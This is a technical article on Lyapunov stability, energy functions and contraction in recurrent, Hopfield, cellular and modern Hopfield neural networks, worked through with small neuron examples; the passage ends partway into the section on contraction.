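# Lyapunov analysis of recurrent and convolutional neural networks, and the limits of their differential equation models

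## Neural networks as dynamical systems and what stability means

A dynamical system is a rule that updates a list of numbers, called the state, from one moment to the next. Many neural networks are dynamical systems. A recurrent neural network (RNN) computes its next state from its present state and the current input. After training, this rule is fixed and can be run for any number of steps. Over a long run, the state may settle, keep changing within limits, or grow until the numbers overflow. In his 1892 thesis, the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov showed how to tell these outcomes apart without solving the equations of motion. He was interested in rotating masses of fluid, but engineers adopted his methods for aerospace guidance during the Cold War, and control theorists now apply them to neural networks.

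### The equations

The simplest RNN has a state $x_k$ (a vector with one entry per unit), an input $u_k$, and the update

$$x_{k+1} = f(W x_k + B u_k).$$

The entry $W_{ij}$ of the weight matrix sets how strongly unit $j$ drives unit $i$, and $B$ feeds in the input. The activation function $f$ acts on each entry separately. Common choices are $\tanh$, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, and ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Bonassi, Farina and colleagues (2021), in *On Recurrent Neural Networks for learning-based control*, write recurrent networks in the general form $x_{k+1} = F(x_k, u_k)$ with an output $y_k = g(x_k, u_k)$. This form also covers more elaborate designs such as the long short-term memory network (LSTM), where "gates" with values between 0 and 1 set how much of a stored memory is kept at each step. The state of an LSTM is the pair of its memory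 and its last output, and the definitions below apply to that pair unchanged.

If time runs continuously, a differential equation replaces the update. Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Contracting Neural Networks*, work with the two standard forms, which (absorbing $B$ into $u$) are

$$\dot x = -x + f(Wx + u) \quad \text{(firing-rate)}, \qquad \dot x = -x + W f(x) + u \quad \text{(Hopfield)}.$$

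The term $-x$ is a leak, so activity decays to zero when there is no drive. In the firing-rate form, a unit adds up what it receives and then squashes the sum, while in the Hopfield form each unit squashes its own activity before sending it on. The literature uses many names for these equations. According to *Before and beyond the Wilson-Cowan equations* (2019), the neuroscientist Stephen Grossberg calls the Hopfield form the additive short-term memory equation. For a constant input, substituting $v = Wx + u$ turns the firing-rate equation into the Hopfield equation, since $\dot v = W\dot x = -v + W f(v) + u$.

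A stability proof for the firing-rate equation does not cover the RNN with the same weights. A computer can approximate the equation by small steps, $x_{k+1} = x_k + h\,(-x_k + f(Wx_k + u))$, and setting $h = 1$ gives exactly the RNN update, but a step that large can change the behaviour. Take a single unit with weight −2 and no input. In $\dot x = -x + \tanh(-2x)$ both terms push $x$ towards zero, so it converges to zero from every start. The discrete unit $x_{k+1} = \tanh(-2x_k)$ overshoots zero at each step and, from any nonzero start, ends up alternating between about 0.96 and −0.96. For the conditions that Gokhale and colleagues study, weights that pass the discrete-time test also pass the continuous-time one.

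A convolutional neural network (CNN) applies the same small filter at every position of an image. Convolution is a linear operation, so a CNN layer still has the form $f(Az + b)$, where $A$ is a large matrix with many repeated entries. Such layers can be used inside a recurrent loop. *Diagnosing and Preventing Instabilities in Recurrent Video Processing* (Tanay, Sootla and colleagues, 2020) describes video networks as $h_t = \phi(h_{t-1}, x_t)$, $y_t = \psi(h_t)$, where $x_t$ is the incoming frame, $y_t$ is the cleaned-up frame and $\phi$ is a stack of convolutional layers. This is an RNN whose state $h_t$ is a set of images.

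A CNN without a loop is a finite chain of layers. Ehrhardt, Murari and Sherry (2025), in *Stable neural networks and connections to continuous dynamical systems*, write it as $\Phi = \Phi_\ell \circ \dots \circ \Phi_1$, with one map per layer, so that the layer number can serve as time. The analogy is limited because the chain stops after $\ell$ steps, each step has its own weights, and the state may change size between layers. Statements about behavior "as time goes to infinity" therefore have no direct meaning for such a network, but one can ask how much the whole chain stretches a small difference between inputs.

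### Equilibria, attractors and basins

Most of the vocabulary can be illustrated on a single neuron that feeds back on itself, in Hopfield form and without input:

$$\dot x = -x + w \tanh x.$$

An equilibrium is a state that the dynamics leave unchanged, here a solution of $x = w\tanh x$. For $w = 0.5$, the only equilibrium is zero. For $w = 2$, the equilibria are zero and about ±1.915. A state that starts at 0.001 then moves up to 1.915, and one that starts at −0.001 moves down to −1.915.

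An attractor is a set of states that trajectories do not leave and that all nearby trajectories approach. Its basin of attraction is the set of starting states that lead to it. For $w = 2$, the basin of 1.915 is the positive half-line, and zero is an equilibrium but not an attractor. The discrete unit alternated between the two states ±0.96, which together form an attractor that contains no equilibrium.

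*Underactuated Robotics* (Tedrake, 2024), the notes for an MIT course, uses the firing-rate version, $\dot x = -x + \tanh(wx)$, as one of the simplest models of persistent memory. The model has one equilibrium for $w \le 1$ and three for $w > 1$. When $w > 1$, the neuron can store one bit, because the sign of its initial state determines where it settles.

### Degrees of stability

An equilibrium $x^*$ is *Lyapunov stable* if trajectories that start close enough to it stay as close as one likes: for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a $\delta > 0$ such that $\|x(0) - x^*\| < \delta$ implies $\|x(t) - x^*\| < \varepsilon$ for all $t \geq 0$. The trajectories need not return to $x^*$. For example, a neuron with a linear activation and feedback weight 1 obeys $\dot x = -x + x = 0$, so if its state is moved 0.01 away from an equilibrium, it stays 0.01 away forever.

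*Asymptotic stability* also requires nearby trajectories to converge to $x^*$. Convergence alone is not enough for stability, because a trajectory can move far from $x^*$ before returning. Tedrake gives an example in polar coordinates, $\dot r = r(1-r)$, $\dot\theta = \sin^2(\theta/2)$. Every trajectory except the one resting at the origin tends to the point $r = 1$, $\theta = 0$. But the angle never decreases, so a state nudged slightly past that point travels all the way round the circle before it comes back. A common controller for swinging up a pendulum behaves this way near the upright position, so engineers switch to a different controller for balancing. Definitions in the machine-learning literature sometimes omit the requirement that trajectories stay close. Ehrhardt and colleagues define asymptotic stability by convergence only, and the point in Tedrake's example would satisfy the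 local version of their definition.

*Exponential stability* requires the state to converge to equilibrium at least exponentially fast: $\|x(t) - x^*\| \le C e^{-\alpha t}\|x(0) - x^*\|$ for some positive $C$ and $\alpha$. The neuron with $w = 1$ is asymptotically stable but not exponentially stable. Near zero, $\tanh x \approx x - x^3/3$, so $\dot x \approx -x^3/3$ and the state shrinks roughly like $\sqrt{3/(2t)}$. It reaches 0.1 at about $t = 150$ and 0.01 at about $t = 15{,}000$. With $w = 0.5$, going from 0.1 to 0.01 takes fewer than five units of time.

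Each property can be local or global. The system $\dot x = -x + x^3$ has an asymptotically stable equilibrium at zero, but its basin is only the interval from −1 to 1, so a trajectory that starts at 1.01 diverges to infinity. Global asymptotic stability means that trajectories from every starting point converge to the same equilibrium, which must therefore be the only one. This suits a network meant to track its input but rules out one meant to hold several memories. An energy function that can have many minima is a better tool for analyzing a memory network.

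### Stability with an input

The system so far has had no external input, but a working network receives input all the time. *Bounded-input bounded-output* (BIBO) stability requires only that inputs of limited size always produce outputs of limited size. This is a sensible test for ReLU networks, whose outputs can be arbitrarily large. It is nearly uninformative for networks with bounded activations, as Tanay and colleagues point out, because applying a squashing function to the output of an unstable model makes the model BIBO stable by construction, while in practice its output just saturates. The neuron with $w = 2$ is also BIBO stable, although its equilibrium at zero is unstable.

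*Input-to-state stability* (ISS), a notion due to the control theorist Eduardo Sontag, is much more demanding. In discrete time it requires

$$\|x_k\| \le \beta(\|x_0\|, k) + \gamma\big(\max_j \|u_j\|\big),$$

where $\beta$ increases with the size of the starting state and decays to zero as $k$ grows, and $\gamma$ is an increasing function with $\gamma(0) = 0$. (The equilibrium is at zero here; if it lies elsewhere, shift the coordinates.) The influence of the start fades, and what remains is no larger than the input warrants. The neuron with $w = 2$ fails, because with zero input it can sit at 1.915 indefinitely. With $w = 0.5$ and an input $u(t)$ added to the equation, it passes: $|x(t)|$ shrinks at a rate of at least $|x|/2 - |u|$, which integrates to $|x(t)| \le e^{-t/2}|x(0)| + 2\max|u|$.

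One might expect global asymptotic stability without input to be enough. For linear systems it is, and for nonlinear ones it is not. Sontag (2021), in *The ISS Philosophy as a Unifying Framework for Stability-Like Behavior*, gives the example

$$\dot x = -x + (x^2 + 1)\,u.$$

With $u = 0$ this is $\dot x = -x$, and every trajectory decays exponentially to zero. With $u = 1$ it becomes $\dot x = x^2 - x + 1$. The derivative is then always at least 3/4, and a trajectory starting at zero reaches infinity at about $t = 2.4$. The state can grow without limit even when the input decays to zero. For example, under $u(t) = 1/\sqrt{2t+2}$ the trajectory from $x(0) = \sqrt 2$ is $\sqrt{2t+2}$. Testing a network only with its input switched off can therefore miss this instability.

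Sontag notes that a series of ISS systems, each driving the next, is also ISS, which is useful for networks with several recurrent layers. For LSTMs, *Enhancing AI System Resiliency* (2025) proves ISS when a certain matrix for each layer has all its eigenvalues smaller than 1 in absolute value. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. It is weaker than the one in an earlier theorem of Terzi and colleagues because the proof uses a set of states that the LSTM never leaves.

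Bonassi and colleagues prefer an incremental form of ISS, which bounds the distance between two trajectories by the distance between their initial states and between their inputs. The state of a trained RNN usually has no physical meaning, so nobody can measure its correct initial value, but under incremental ISS the effect of the initial state fades over time. Contraction is a closely related property, under which any two trajectories with the same input approach each other exponentially.

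### Lyapunov's two methods

Linearisation replaces the system near an equilibrium by its best linear approximation. The tool is the Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives, which describes how the dynamics carry a small change of state. For the Hopfield form it is

$$J = -I + W\,\mathrm{diag}(f'(x^*)),$$

and for the discrete RNN it is $\mathrm{diag}(f'(Wx^* + Bu))\,W$. In continuous time the equilibrium is locally exponentially stable if every eigenvalue of $J$ has a negative real part, and unstable if any has a positive one. In discrete time the test is whether the eigenvalues lie inside the unit circle.

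For the single neuron, the Jacobian is one number, $-1 + w(1 - \tanh^2 x^*)$. At zero it equals $w - 1$, so zero is stable when $w = 0.5$, where the Jacobian is −0.5, and unstable when $w = 2$, where it is +1. For $w = 2$, the Jacobian at the outer equilibria, ±1.915, is about −0.83, so both are stable. When $w = 1$, the Jacobian at zero is 0 and the test is inconclusive. Linearisation also describes only the behaviour near an equilibrium, so it does not give the size of the basin of attraction.

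The direct method can answer the global question. It needs a Lyapunov function, a function $V$ of the state that acts like an energy and never increases along any trajectory. The rate of change of $V$ follows from the chain rule, $\dot V = \nabla V(x) \cdot F(x)$ for a system $\dot x = F(x)$, so nobody has to solve the equation. With the equilibrium at zero, the conditions Tedrake lists are these:

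- If $V(0) = 0$, $V > 0$ elsewhere and $\dot V \le 0$ in some region around zero, then zero is Lyapunov stable.
- If in addition $\dot V < 0$ everywhere in the region except at zero, then zero is asymptotically stable.
- If $\dot V \le -\alpha V$ for some $\alpha > 0$, then zero is exponentially stable.
- If the strict inequality holds in the whole space and $V \to \infty$ as $\|x\| \to \infty$, then the asymptotic stability is global. The growth condition prevents a trajectory from escaping to infinity while $V$ keeps falling.

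The exponential condition in the notes also needs $V$ to be comparable in size to a power of $\|x\|$, as any positive-definite quadratic function is. For example, $V = e^{-1/x^2}$ does not meet this requirement. It satisfies $\dot V = -2V$ for the system $\dot x = -x^3$, but the solutions decay only like $1/\sqrt{t}$. For discrete systems, the difference $V(x_{k+1}) - V(x_k)$ replaces $\dot V$.

For the neuron with $w = 0.5$, try $V = x^2/2$. Then

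$$\dot V = x\dot x = -x^2 + 0.5\,x\tanh x \le -x^2 + 0.5\,x^2 = -V,$$

because $\tanh x$ has the same sign as $x$ and is never larger in size. $V$ is quadratic and grows without limit, so zero is globally exponentially stable, with $|x(t)| \le e^{-t/2}|x(0)|$. The same $V$ settles the case that defeated linearisation: for $w = 1$, $\dot V = -x^2 + x\tanh x$ is negative everywhere except at zero, so zero is globally asymptotically stable. For $w = 2$ no choice of $V$ could prove global stability of anything, since there are three equilibria.

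A Lyapunov function can still certify part of a basin. If $\dot V$ is negative everywhere in a bounded set $\{V \le c\}$ except at the equilibrium, every trajectory that starts in the set stays there and converges to the equilibrium. With $w = 2$ and $V = (x - 1.915)^2/2$, this argument proves convergence from starting points between 0 and about 3.83. The true basin is the entire positive half-line, so the certificate underestimates it, as Lyapunov certificates often do.

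Tedrake also shows how a single $V$ can prove stability for a system that is only partly known. Suppose $\dot x = -x + \alpha x^3$, where $\alpha$ is known only to lie between 3/4 and 3/2. With $V = x^2/2$, $\dot V = -x^2 + \alpha x^4$ is negative for every such $\alpha$ as long as $0 < |x| < \sqrt{2/3} \approx 0.82$. Not knowing $\alpha$ makes the guaranteed region smaller, and the argument depends on the true equation having the assumed form.

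Often the best $V$ available satisfies only $\dot V \le 0$. For example, the energy of a pendulum with friction has zero rate of change whenever the pendulum is momentarily still, including at the top of each swing. LaSalle's theorem shows that if trajectories stay bounded, they converge to the largest set of states where $\dot V = 0$ and where the system can remain. A pendulum cannot remain at the top of a swing, so this set contains only its equilibria.

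For systems with inputs, Sontag reports an exact counterpart: a system is ISS if and only if it has a smooth, energy-like $V$ with $\dot V \le -\alpha(\|x\|) + \gamma(\|u\|)$, where $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are increasing functions that start at zero and grow without limit. The input can raise $V$, but no faster than $\gamma(\|u\|)$. The weakness of the direct method is that there is no general recipe for finding $V$, and even checking a proposed $V$ can be hard for a network with thousands of units.

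### Two other things called stability

Papers on neural networks use "stability" for at least two properties besides the behaviour of the state over time. One is the sensitivity of the output to small changes in the input. The usual measure is the Lipschitz constant, the smallest $L$ for which $\|\Phi(x) - \Phi(y)\| \le L\|x - y\|$ for all inputs $x$ and $y$. For a smooth map, it is the largest norm the Jacobian attains anywhere, so it describes the worst case over all inputs, whereas the Jacobian at one point describes the map only near that point. Ehrhardt and colleagues show that if a classifier's top class leads the runner-up by a margin $m$, no change to the input smaller than $m/(2L)$ can alter the predicted class. For a chain of layers, the product of the layers' constants is an upper bound on $L$, so ten layers with constant 2 give a bound of 1,024. This bound is often very loose.

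Stability of the state and insensitivity of the output can come apart. The neuron with $w = 2$ settles from every start, yet starts at 0.001 and −0.001 end 3.83 apart. A linear system can mislead in a different way. The update $x_{k+1} = Ax_k$ with

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 10 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

has both eigenvalues at 0.5 and converges to zero from everywhere, but its first step can stretch a small disturbance tenfold. In a chain that ends after one or two layers, the eventual decay would come too late to matter.

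The other property is stability of training. Gradient descent adjusts the weights using derivatives of the error, and by the chain rule the derivative for an early layer contains a product of the Jacobians of all the later layers. If their norms are mostly well below 1, the product shrinks almost to zero and the early layers stop learning. Ehrhardt and colleagues trained a plain 12-layer network to separate two interleaved spirals of points, and it reached 51% accuracy, about the same as guessing. A two-layer version reached 79%, and a 12-layer residual network (ResNet), in which each layer adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it, reached 100%.

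A strongly stable state can make training harder. In the neuron with $w = 0.5$, the effect of a change in the starting state shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-t/2}$, so less than 1/20,000 of it remains after 20 units of time. The Lyapunov proof guarantees this decay, but the decay also leaves gradient descent with almost no signal about anything the neuron should have retained from the start.

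## Energy functions for networks with several resting states

For a network that holds several memories, the strongest possible guarantee is that every trajectory converges to some equilibrium. Hirsch (1989), in *Convergent Activation Dynamics in Continuous Time Networks*, calls such a network convergent. The usual way to prove convergence is to find a Lyapunov function with many minima. Researchers call this function an energy even when it has no physical meaning.

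The physicist John Hopfield made this idea famous in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (1982), which described a memory made of two-state units that switch one at a time. Each stored pattern is an equilibrium. If the network starts from a damaged copy of a pattern, its energy should fall until it reaches the intact one.

### Hopfield's energy

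Real neurons and amplifiers respond gradually. Hopfield (1984), in *Neurons with graded response have collective computational properties like those of two-state neurons*, therefore replaced the switches with the Hopfield form of the continuous-time equation. Unit by unit, with all resistances and capacitances set to 1 and a constant input $u$, it is

$$\dot x_i = -x_i + \sum_j W_{ij}\,y_j + u_i, \qquad y_i = f(x_i).$$

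The energy is a function of the outputs $y_i$:

$$E = -\tfrac12\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}\,y_i y_j - \sum_i u_i y_i + \sum_i \int_0^{y_i} f^{-1}(s)\,ds.$$

The 1984 paper has a plus sign before the input term, but its next line is correct only if that sign is a minus. The first term is low when units joined by positive weights agree and units joined by negative weights disagree. The integral penalises outputs close to their limits.

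The proof that $E$ falls takes four steps.

1. Differentiate with respect to one output. Since $f^{-1}(y_i) = x_i$, this gives $\partial E/\partial y_i = -\tfrac12\sum_j (W_{ij} + W_{ji})\,y_j - u_i + x_i$.
2. If the weights are symmetric, $W_{ij} = W_{ji}$, the right-hand side is exactly $-\dot x_i$.
3. By the chain rule, $\dot E = \sum_i (\partial E/\partial y_i)\,\dot y_i = -\sum_i \dot x_i \dot y_i$.
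4. Since $\dot y_i = f'(x_i)\,\dot x_i$, this equals $-\sum_i f'(x_i)\,\dot x_i^2$, which is never positive if $f$ is increasing.

For $\tanh$ the slope $f'$ is positive everywhere, so $E$ stops decreasing only at an equilibrium. $E$ is bounded below because the outputs lie between −1 and 1, and the leak keeps the state bounded. By LaSalle's theorem, every trajectory then approaches the set of equilibria. If the equilibria are isolated points, each trajectory converges to one of them.

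Without symmetry, step 2 fails because the derivative keeps an extra term $\tfrac12\sum_j (W_{ij} - W_{ji})\,y_j$, which can increase or decrease $E$. If some unit has a decreasing activation, step 4 fails instead, because that unit contributes a positive term to $\dot E$.

### Two neurons that settle and two that oscillate

Take two $\tanh$ neurons that excite each other with $W_{12} = W_{21} = 2$ and have no self-connection or input:

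$$\dot x_1 = -x_1 + 2\tanh x_2, \qquad \dot x_2 = -x_2 + 2\tanh x_1.$$

At an equilibrium the two states must be equal, so each solves $x = 2\tanh x$. The equilibria are $(0,0)$, $(1.915, 1.915)$ and $(-1.915, -1.915)$. The origin is a saddle because the Jacobian there has eigenvalues 1 and −3. The state moves away from it along $(1,1)$ and returns along $(1,-1)$. The other two equilibria are stable because their eigenvalues are about −0.83 and −1.17.

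The energy is 0 at the origin and about $-0.65$ at the outer equilibria. Both outputs there have size 0.9575, so the weight term contributes $-2 \times 0.9575^2 \approx -1.834$, and each of the two integrals contributes about 0.590. The sign of $x_1 + x_2$ never changes, so the basins are easy to find. A start at $(1.5, -0.5)$ has a positive sum and ends at $(1.915, 1.915)$, so the network has in effect corrected the second entry.

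The number of stable states, or memories, depends on the steepness of the activation. Hopfield showed that for very steep activations the stable states match those of the two-state network. As the activation flattens, the energy minima move inward, merge with saddles and vanish one at a time, until only the minimum at zero remains. In the pair above, reducing both weights from 2 to 1 or less has the same effect.

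Now change the weights to

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -2 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Neuron 1 excites neuron 2, but neuron 2 inhibits neuron 1. An equilibrium must satisfy $x_1 = 2(\tanh x_1 - \tanh x_2)$ and $x_2 = 2(\tanh x_1 + \tanh x_2)$. Both states cannot be positive, because subtracting the first equation from the second would give $x_2 > x_1$, while the first equation alone would require $x_1 > x_2$. A state with only one nonzero entry doesn't satisfy the equations either. The equations keep their form under a 90-degree rotation, so the same argument excludes the other quadrants and zero is the only equilibrium. The Jacobian there has eigenvalues $1 \pm 2i$, so nearby states spiral outward.

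The state stays bounded because the drive on each neuron is always smaller than 4 in size. By the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem, a bounded trajectory in the plane that stays away from equilibria approaches a closed loop. Every starting state except zero therefore leads to a lasting oscillation. Hopfield's $E$ rises at some states of this network, such as $(1, 1.915)$, where its rate of change is about +0.31. No other energy function could fall strictly along every moving trajectory, because any function of the state returns to its starting value after one lap of the loop.

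The same two equations also illustrate the other premise. They describe a network with symmetric weights $W_{11} = W_{12} = W_{21} = 2$ and $W_{22} = -2$, whose second neuron has the decreasing activation $-\tanh$.

### The Cohen–Grossberg theorem

A year before Hopfield's continuous model appeared, Cohen and Grossberg (1983) had published a Lyapunov function for a much wider class of systems,

$$\dot x_i = a_i(x_i)\Big[b_i(x_i) - \sum_k c_{ik}\,d_k(x_k)\Big].$$

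Here $a_i \ge 0$ sets how fast unit $i$ reacts, $b_i$ is its own tendency to grow or decay, $d_k$ is the signal that unit $k$ sends out, and the matrix of $c_{ik}$ is symmetric. Their function is

$$V = -\sum_i \int_0^{x_i} b_i(\xi)\,d_i'(\xi)\,d\xi + \tfrac12 \sum_{j,k} c_{jk}\,d_j(x_j)\,d_k(x_k).$$

Symmetry again does its work in the first derivative, $\partial V/\partial x_i = -d_i'(x_i)\,[\,b_i - \sum_k c_{ik} d_k\,]$. Multiplying by $\dot x_i$ and summing gives

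$$\dot V = -\sum_i a_i\,d_i'\,\Big[b_i - \sum_k c_{ik} d_k\Big]^2,$$

which is never positive if no $d_i$ ever decreases. Setting $a_i = 1$, $b_i = -x_i + u_i$, $c = -W$ and $d = f$ recovers Hopfield's equation and energy. Other choices give the Lotka–Volterra equations for competing species and a model of selection among large molecules. Cohen and Grossberg's convergence theorem also assumes that the $c_{ik}$ are not negative, so that units only compete. They needed this to keep the states positive and bounded, and the calculation of $\dot V$ does not use it.

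No physical circuit has exactly symmetric weights, so it matters how much asymmetry the result tolerates. Hopfield expected approximate symmetry to be enough, and cited what he called anecdotal support: John Platt had deleted random connections from a symmetric network in simulation. Cohen and Grossberg had an example that points the other way. Three species compete according to

$$\dot x_1 = x_1(1 - x_1 - \alpha x_2 - \beta x_3),$$

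and the other two equations follow by rotating the indices. If $\beta > 1 > \alpha$ and $\alpha + \beta > 2$, every positive start with unequal populations leads to oscillation that never dies out. The values $\alpha = 0.99$ and $\beta = 1.02$ qualify, and so do values as close to 1 as one likes, where the matrix becomes symmetric.

A theorem in Hirsch's review largely resolves the conflict. If a system has a strictly decreasing energy and isolated equilibria, then sufficiently small errors of any kind, including wrong parameters, leave the long-run state close to an equilibrium. The three-species system lacks isolated equilibria in the symmetric limit $\alpha = \beta = 1$, where every state with $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 = 1$ is an equilibrium and nothing returns the state after a small push along that plane. So Hopfield's expectation is sound for a memory with well-separated minima, although the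 errors may have to be very small when the minima are shallow.

### Cellular neural networks

In Hopfield's network any unit may connect to any other. Chua and Yang (1988), in *Cellular Neural Networks*, arranged the units on a grid like the pixels of an image and connected each cell only to its near neighbours. Every cell has the same local weights, which they called a cloning template and wrote with an explicit convolution operator:

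$$\dot x_{ij} = -x_{ij} + (A * y)_{ij} + (B * u)_{ij} + I.$$

The template $A$ filters the cells' outputs, $B$ filters the input image, and $I$ is a constant. The output $y$ equals $x$ when $x$ is between −1 and 1, and otherwise equals the nearer limit. The cellular network is an early recurrent relative of the convolutional network. It applies one filter continuously to its own output until that output stops changing, whereas a convolutional network passes an image through a chain of different filters.

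Chua and Yang assumed symmetric connections and adapted Hopfield's energy to show that the outputs settle. For a shared template, symmetry means that opposite neighbours have equal weights, so a 3×3 template has five free entries instead of nine. If the template's central weight exceeds 1, each output settles at exactly 1 or −1, because a cell with $|x| < 1$ amplifies its own deviation and leaves that range.

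One of their simulations used a 4×4 grid in which each cell receives twice its own output plus the outputs of its four nearest neighbours. They started one inner cell at 1.0 in six runs and varied the rest of the grid. The cell finished close to 6, 4, 2, −2, −4 and −6, its only six stable values. Its final output therefore depended on the rest of the grid as well as its own starting value.

The original proof had a gap because a saturated cell's output stops changing, so the energy can stay constant while the state still moves. Shih (2001), in *Complete Stability for a Class of Cellular Neural Networks*, explains how to rule out a cycle in that region. While all outputs are constant, each cell obeys $\dot x = -x + \text{constant}$ and moves directly toward a fixed value until it converges or some cell leaves saturation. Shih proved convergence for Chua and Yang's output function even when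 the equilibria form a continuum.

The theorem does not require exact symmetry. Shih and Weng (2002), in *On the Templates Corresponding to Cycle-Symmetric Connectivity in Cellular Neural Networks*, showed that for a cross-shaped 3×3 template it is enough that opposite weights have the same sign or are both zero. For example, each cell in a single row might receive input with weight 1 from its left neighbour and weight 3 from its right. If each cell's share of the energy counts three times as much as that of the cell to its left, the two directions balance and the proof still works.

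The theorem does not cover feedback filters with opposite signs on their two sides, and networks with such filters can oscillate. A row of two cells with weight 2 from the left, 2 from itself and −2 from the right has the same weight matrix as the oscillating pair, and it also oscillates with Chua and Yang's output function. This matters for image processing because filters that respond to an edge in a particular direction often have opposite signs on their two sides. Such a filter can still safely serve as the input filter $B$, because the symmetry condition does not apply to $B$.

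### Delays and simultaneous updates

The proof assumes that each unit feels the present output of the others. If signals take a time $\tau$ to arrive, the drive depends on old outputs and step 2 fails even for symmetric weights. One neuron is enough to show the effect:

$$\dot x(t) = -x(t) - 2\tanh x(t-\tau).$$

Without delay, this neuron converges to zero from every start. Linearising at zero and substituting $x = e^{\lambda t}$ gives $\lambda + 1 = -2e^{-\lambda\tau}$, which we can use to find the delay that destabilises it. An oscillation of constant amplitude has $\lambda = i\omega$, which requires $\omega = \sqrt 3$ and $\tau = 2\pi/(3\sqrt 3) \approx 1.21$, in units of the leak's time constant. For longer delays zero is unstable, and the neuron has no other equilibrium.

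Delay does not always make a network unstable. In the two-neuron memory, a small change in one state near $(1.915, 1.915)$ changes the drive on the other by only about 0.17 times as much. The leak outweighs this effect at any delay, so both memories remain locally stable. Zhang, Wang and Liu (2014) report in *A Comprehensive Review of Stability Analysis of Continuous-Time Recurrent Neural Networks* that networks with certain symmetric connections stay stable as long as the delay is below some bound. They also warn that making a hardware circuit faster increases the delay relative to the circuit's time constant and can eventually start an oscillation.

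Updating in discrete steps causes a different failure. In Hopfield's 1982 model, one unit switches at a time, and each switch lowers the energy or leaves it unchanged. If two units, each 1 or −1 and joined by a positive weight, update simultaneously from $(1,-1)$, each copies the other, and the state alternates between $(-1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ forever. If one unit updated first, both would have the same value and neither would change again.

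With symmetric weights, nothing worse than a two-step cycle can happen. Let $s(k)$ be the list of outputs at step $k$, and consider a function of two successive states, $F(k) = -s(k)^{\top} W s(k-1)$. Symmetry gives

$$F(k+1) - F(k) = -\big(s(k+1) - s(k-1)\big)^{\top} W s(k).$$

Each entry of $s(k+1)$ takes the sign of the matching entry of $Ws(k)$. If no entry of $Ws(k)$ is zero, $F$ therefore falls unless $s(k+1) = s(k-1)$. Because there are finitely many states, $F$ cannot fall forever, so the network must end at an equilibrium or in a cycle of two states.

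### Settling on the wrong answer

These theorems don't determine which equilibrium the network will reach, or whether the designer intended it. The classical way to store patterns $\xi^1, \dots, \xi^p$ of 1s and −1s in $N$ units is the Hebbian rule, $W_{ij} = \frac1N \sum_\mu \xi^\mu_i \xi^\mu_j$ for $i \ne j$. Two units that agree in most patterns get a positive weight between them. The resulting matrix is symmetric, so the network settles, but its energy function has more minima than there are stored patterns, and the extra ones are called spurious memories.

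The simplest unintended resting state is the reverse of a stored pattern. Flipping every sign leaves $W_{ij} y_i y_j$ unchanged, so without external input the reversed pattern has the same energy as the original. Others are mixtures of stored patterns. In a large network, for example, each unit can take its majority value across three random stored patterns. The resulting mixture agrees with each pattern on about 75% of the units, and it is an equilibrium because each unit's input has the same sign as the unit. Its energy is about $-0.375N$, compared with $-0.5N$ for a true memory, but the descent can still stop there because it only moves downhill. Storing too many patterns also damages the true memories. With random patterns, recall breaks down beyond about 0.14 patterns per unit.

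Engineers met the same problem when they used these networks for optimisation, with the energy representing the quantity to be minimised. Zhang and colleagues note that a network with many equilibria is likely to return suboptimal answers. Much of the later research therefore looked for conditions that guarantee a single equilibrium.

Changing inputs complicate the analysis further because each constant input has its own energy landscape. Hirsch observes that a network receiving input A, then B, then A again without a reset may end at different equilibria on the two presentations of A. The single neuron with $w = 2$ behaves this way. It starts at rest at 1.915 with zero input, settles at a negative equilibrium under an input of −1, and comes to rest at −1.915 once that input is removed. This behavior lets a memory cell store a bit, but it makes a classifier's answer depend on earlier inputs.

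### Modern Hopfield networks

Up to a constant, the Hebbian energy is the negative sum of the squared overlaps $\xi^\mu \cdot s$ between the state and the stored patterns. In 2016 Dmitry Krotov and Hopfield replaced the square with a faster-growing function, so that the closest pattern dominates the sum and the patterns interfere less with one another. With the $n$-th power, capacity grows like $N^{n-1}$, and with an exponential it grows exponentially in $N$. These networks are called modern Hopfield networks or dense associative memories.

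A version with continuous states has the energy

$$E(x) = \tfrac12\|x\|^2 - \frac1\beta \log \sum_\mu e^{\beta\,\xi^\mu \cdot x},$$

where $\beta$ controls how strongly the best match dominates. Moving straight downhill gives

$$\dot x = -\nabla E = -x + \sum_\mu p_\mu\,\xi^\mu, \qquad p_\mu = \frac{e^{\beta\,\xi^\mu \cdot x}}{\sum_\nu e^{\beta\,\xi^\nu \cdot x}},$$

so $\dot E = -\|\dot x\|^2$ and the energy falls until the state stops. The discrete update $x_{\text{new}} = \sum_\mu p_\mu \xi^\mu$, which changes all entries at once, is safe too. The logarithmic term is convex before its minus sign, so its tangent at $x$ gives an upper bound on $E$. The update minimises that bound exactly, and hence $E(x_{\text{new}}) \le E(x) - \tfrac12\|x_{\text{new}} - x\|^2$. Two-step cycles are impossible.

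The network can still settle at an average of several stored patterns instead of near one of them. When a one-dimensional network stores the two numbers 1 and −1, its equation becomes $\dot x = -x + \tanh(\beta x)$, the one-bit memory from Tedrake's notes. With $\beta = 2$ it settles at ±0.9575, close to the stored values. With $\beta \le 1$ it always settles at zero, the average of the two. In larger networks, a cluster of similar patterns can merge in the same way while distant ones remain separate.

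The discrete update has the same form as attention. Transformers, the design behind current language models, use attention to combine information from different positions in a text. In the discrete update, the state is the query, and the stored patterns are both the keys and the values. But a transformer layer normally applies attention once, with separate learned matrices for keys and values, and the next layer uses different matrices. The convergence proof requires repeated steps on one fixed energy, so it does not apply to a transformer's layers.

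## Contraction: when every starting state leads to the same response

A network with several resting states can respond differently to the same input depending on its state when the input arrives. Contraction rules this out. A system is contracting if any two trajectories under the same input approach each other at an exponential rate in a fixed norm. The definition does not involve an equilibrium, so it also applies to a network whose input keeps changing.

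The norm is usually a weighted one, $\|x\|_P = \sqrt{x^\top P x}$, where $P$ is a symmetric matrix that makes this positive for every nonzero $x$. For a system $\dot x = F(t,x)$, Gokhale and colleagues define contraction at rate $c > 0$ by

$$(F(t,x) - F(t,y))^\top P\,(x-y) \le -c\,\|x-y\|_P^2 \quad \text{for all } x, y, t.$$

The left side is half the rate of change of the squared distance between two trajectories, so the distance shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-ct}$. In discrete time, the update must have a Lipschitz constant $\rho < 1$ in the chosen norm.

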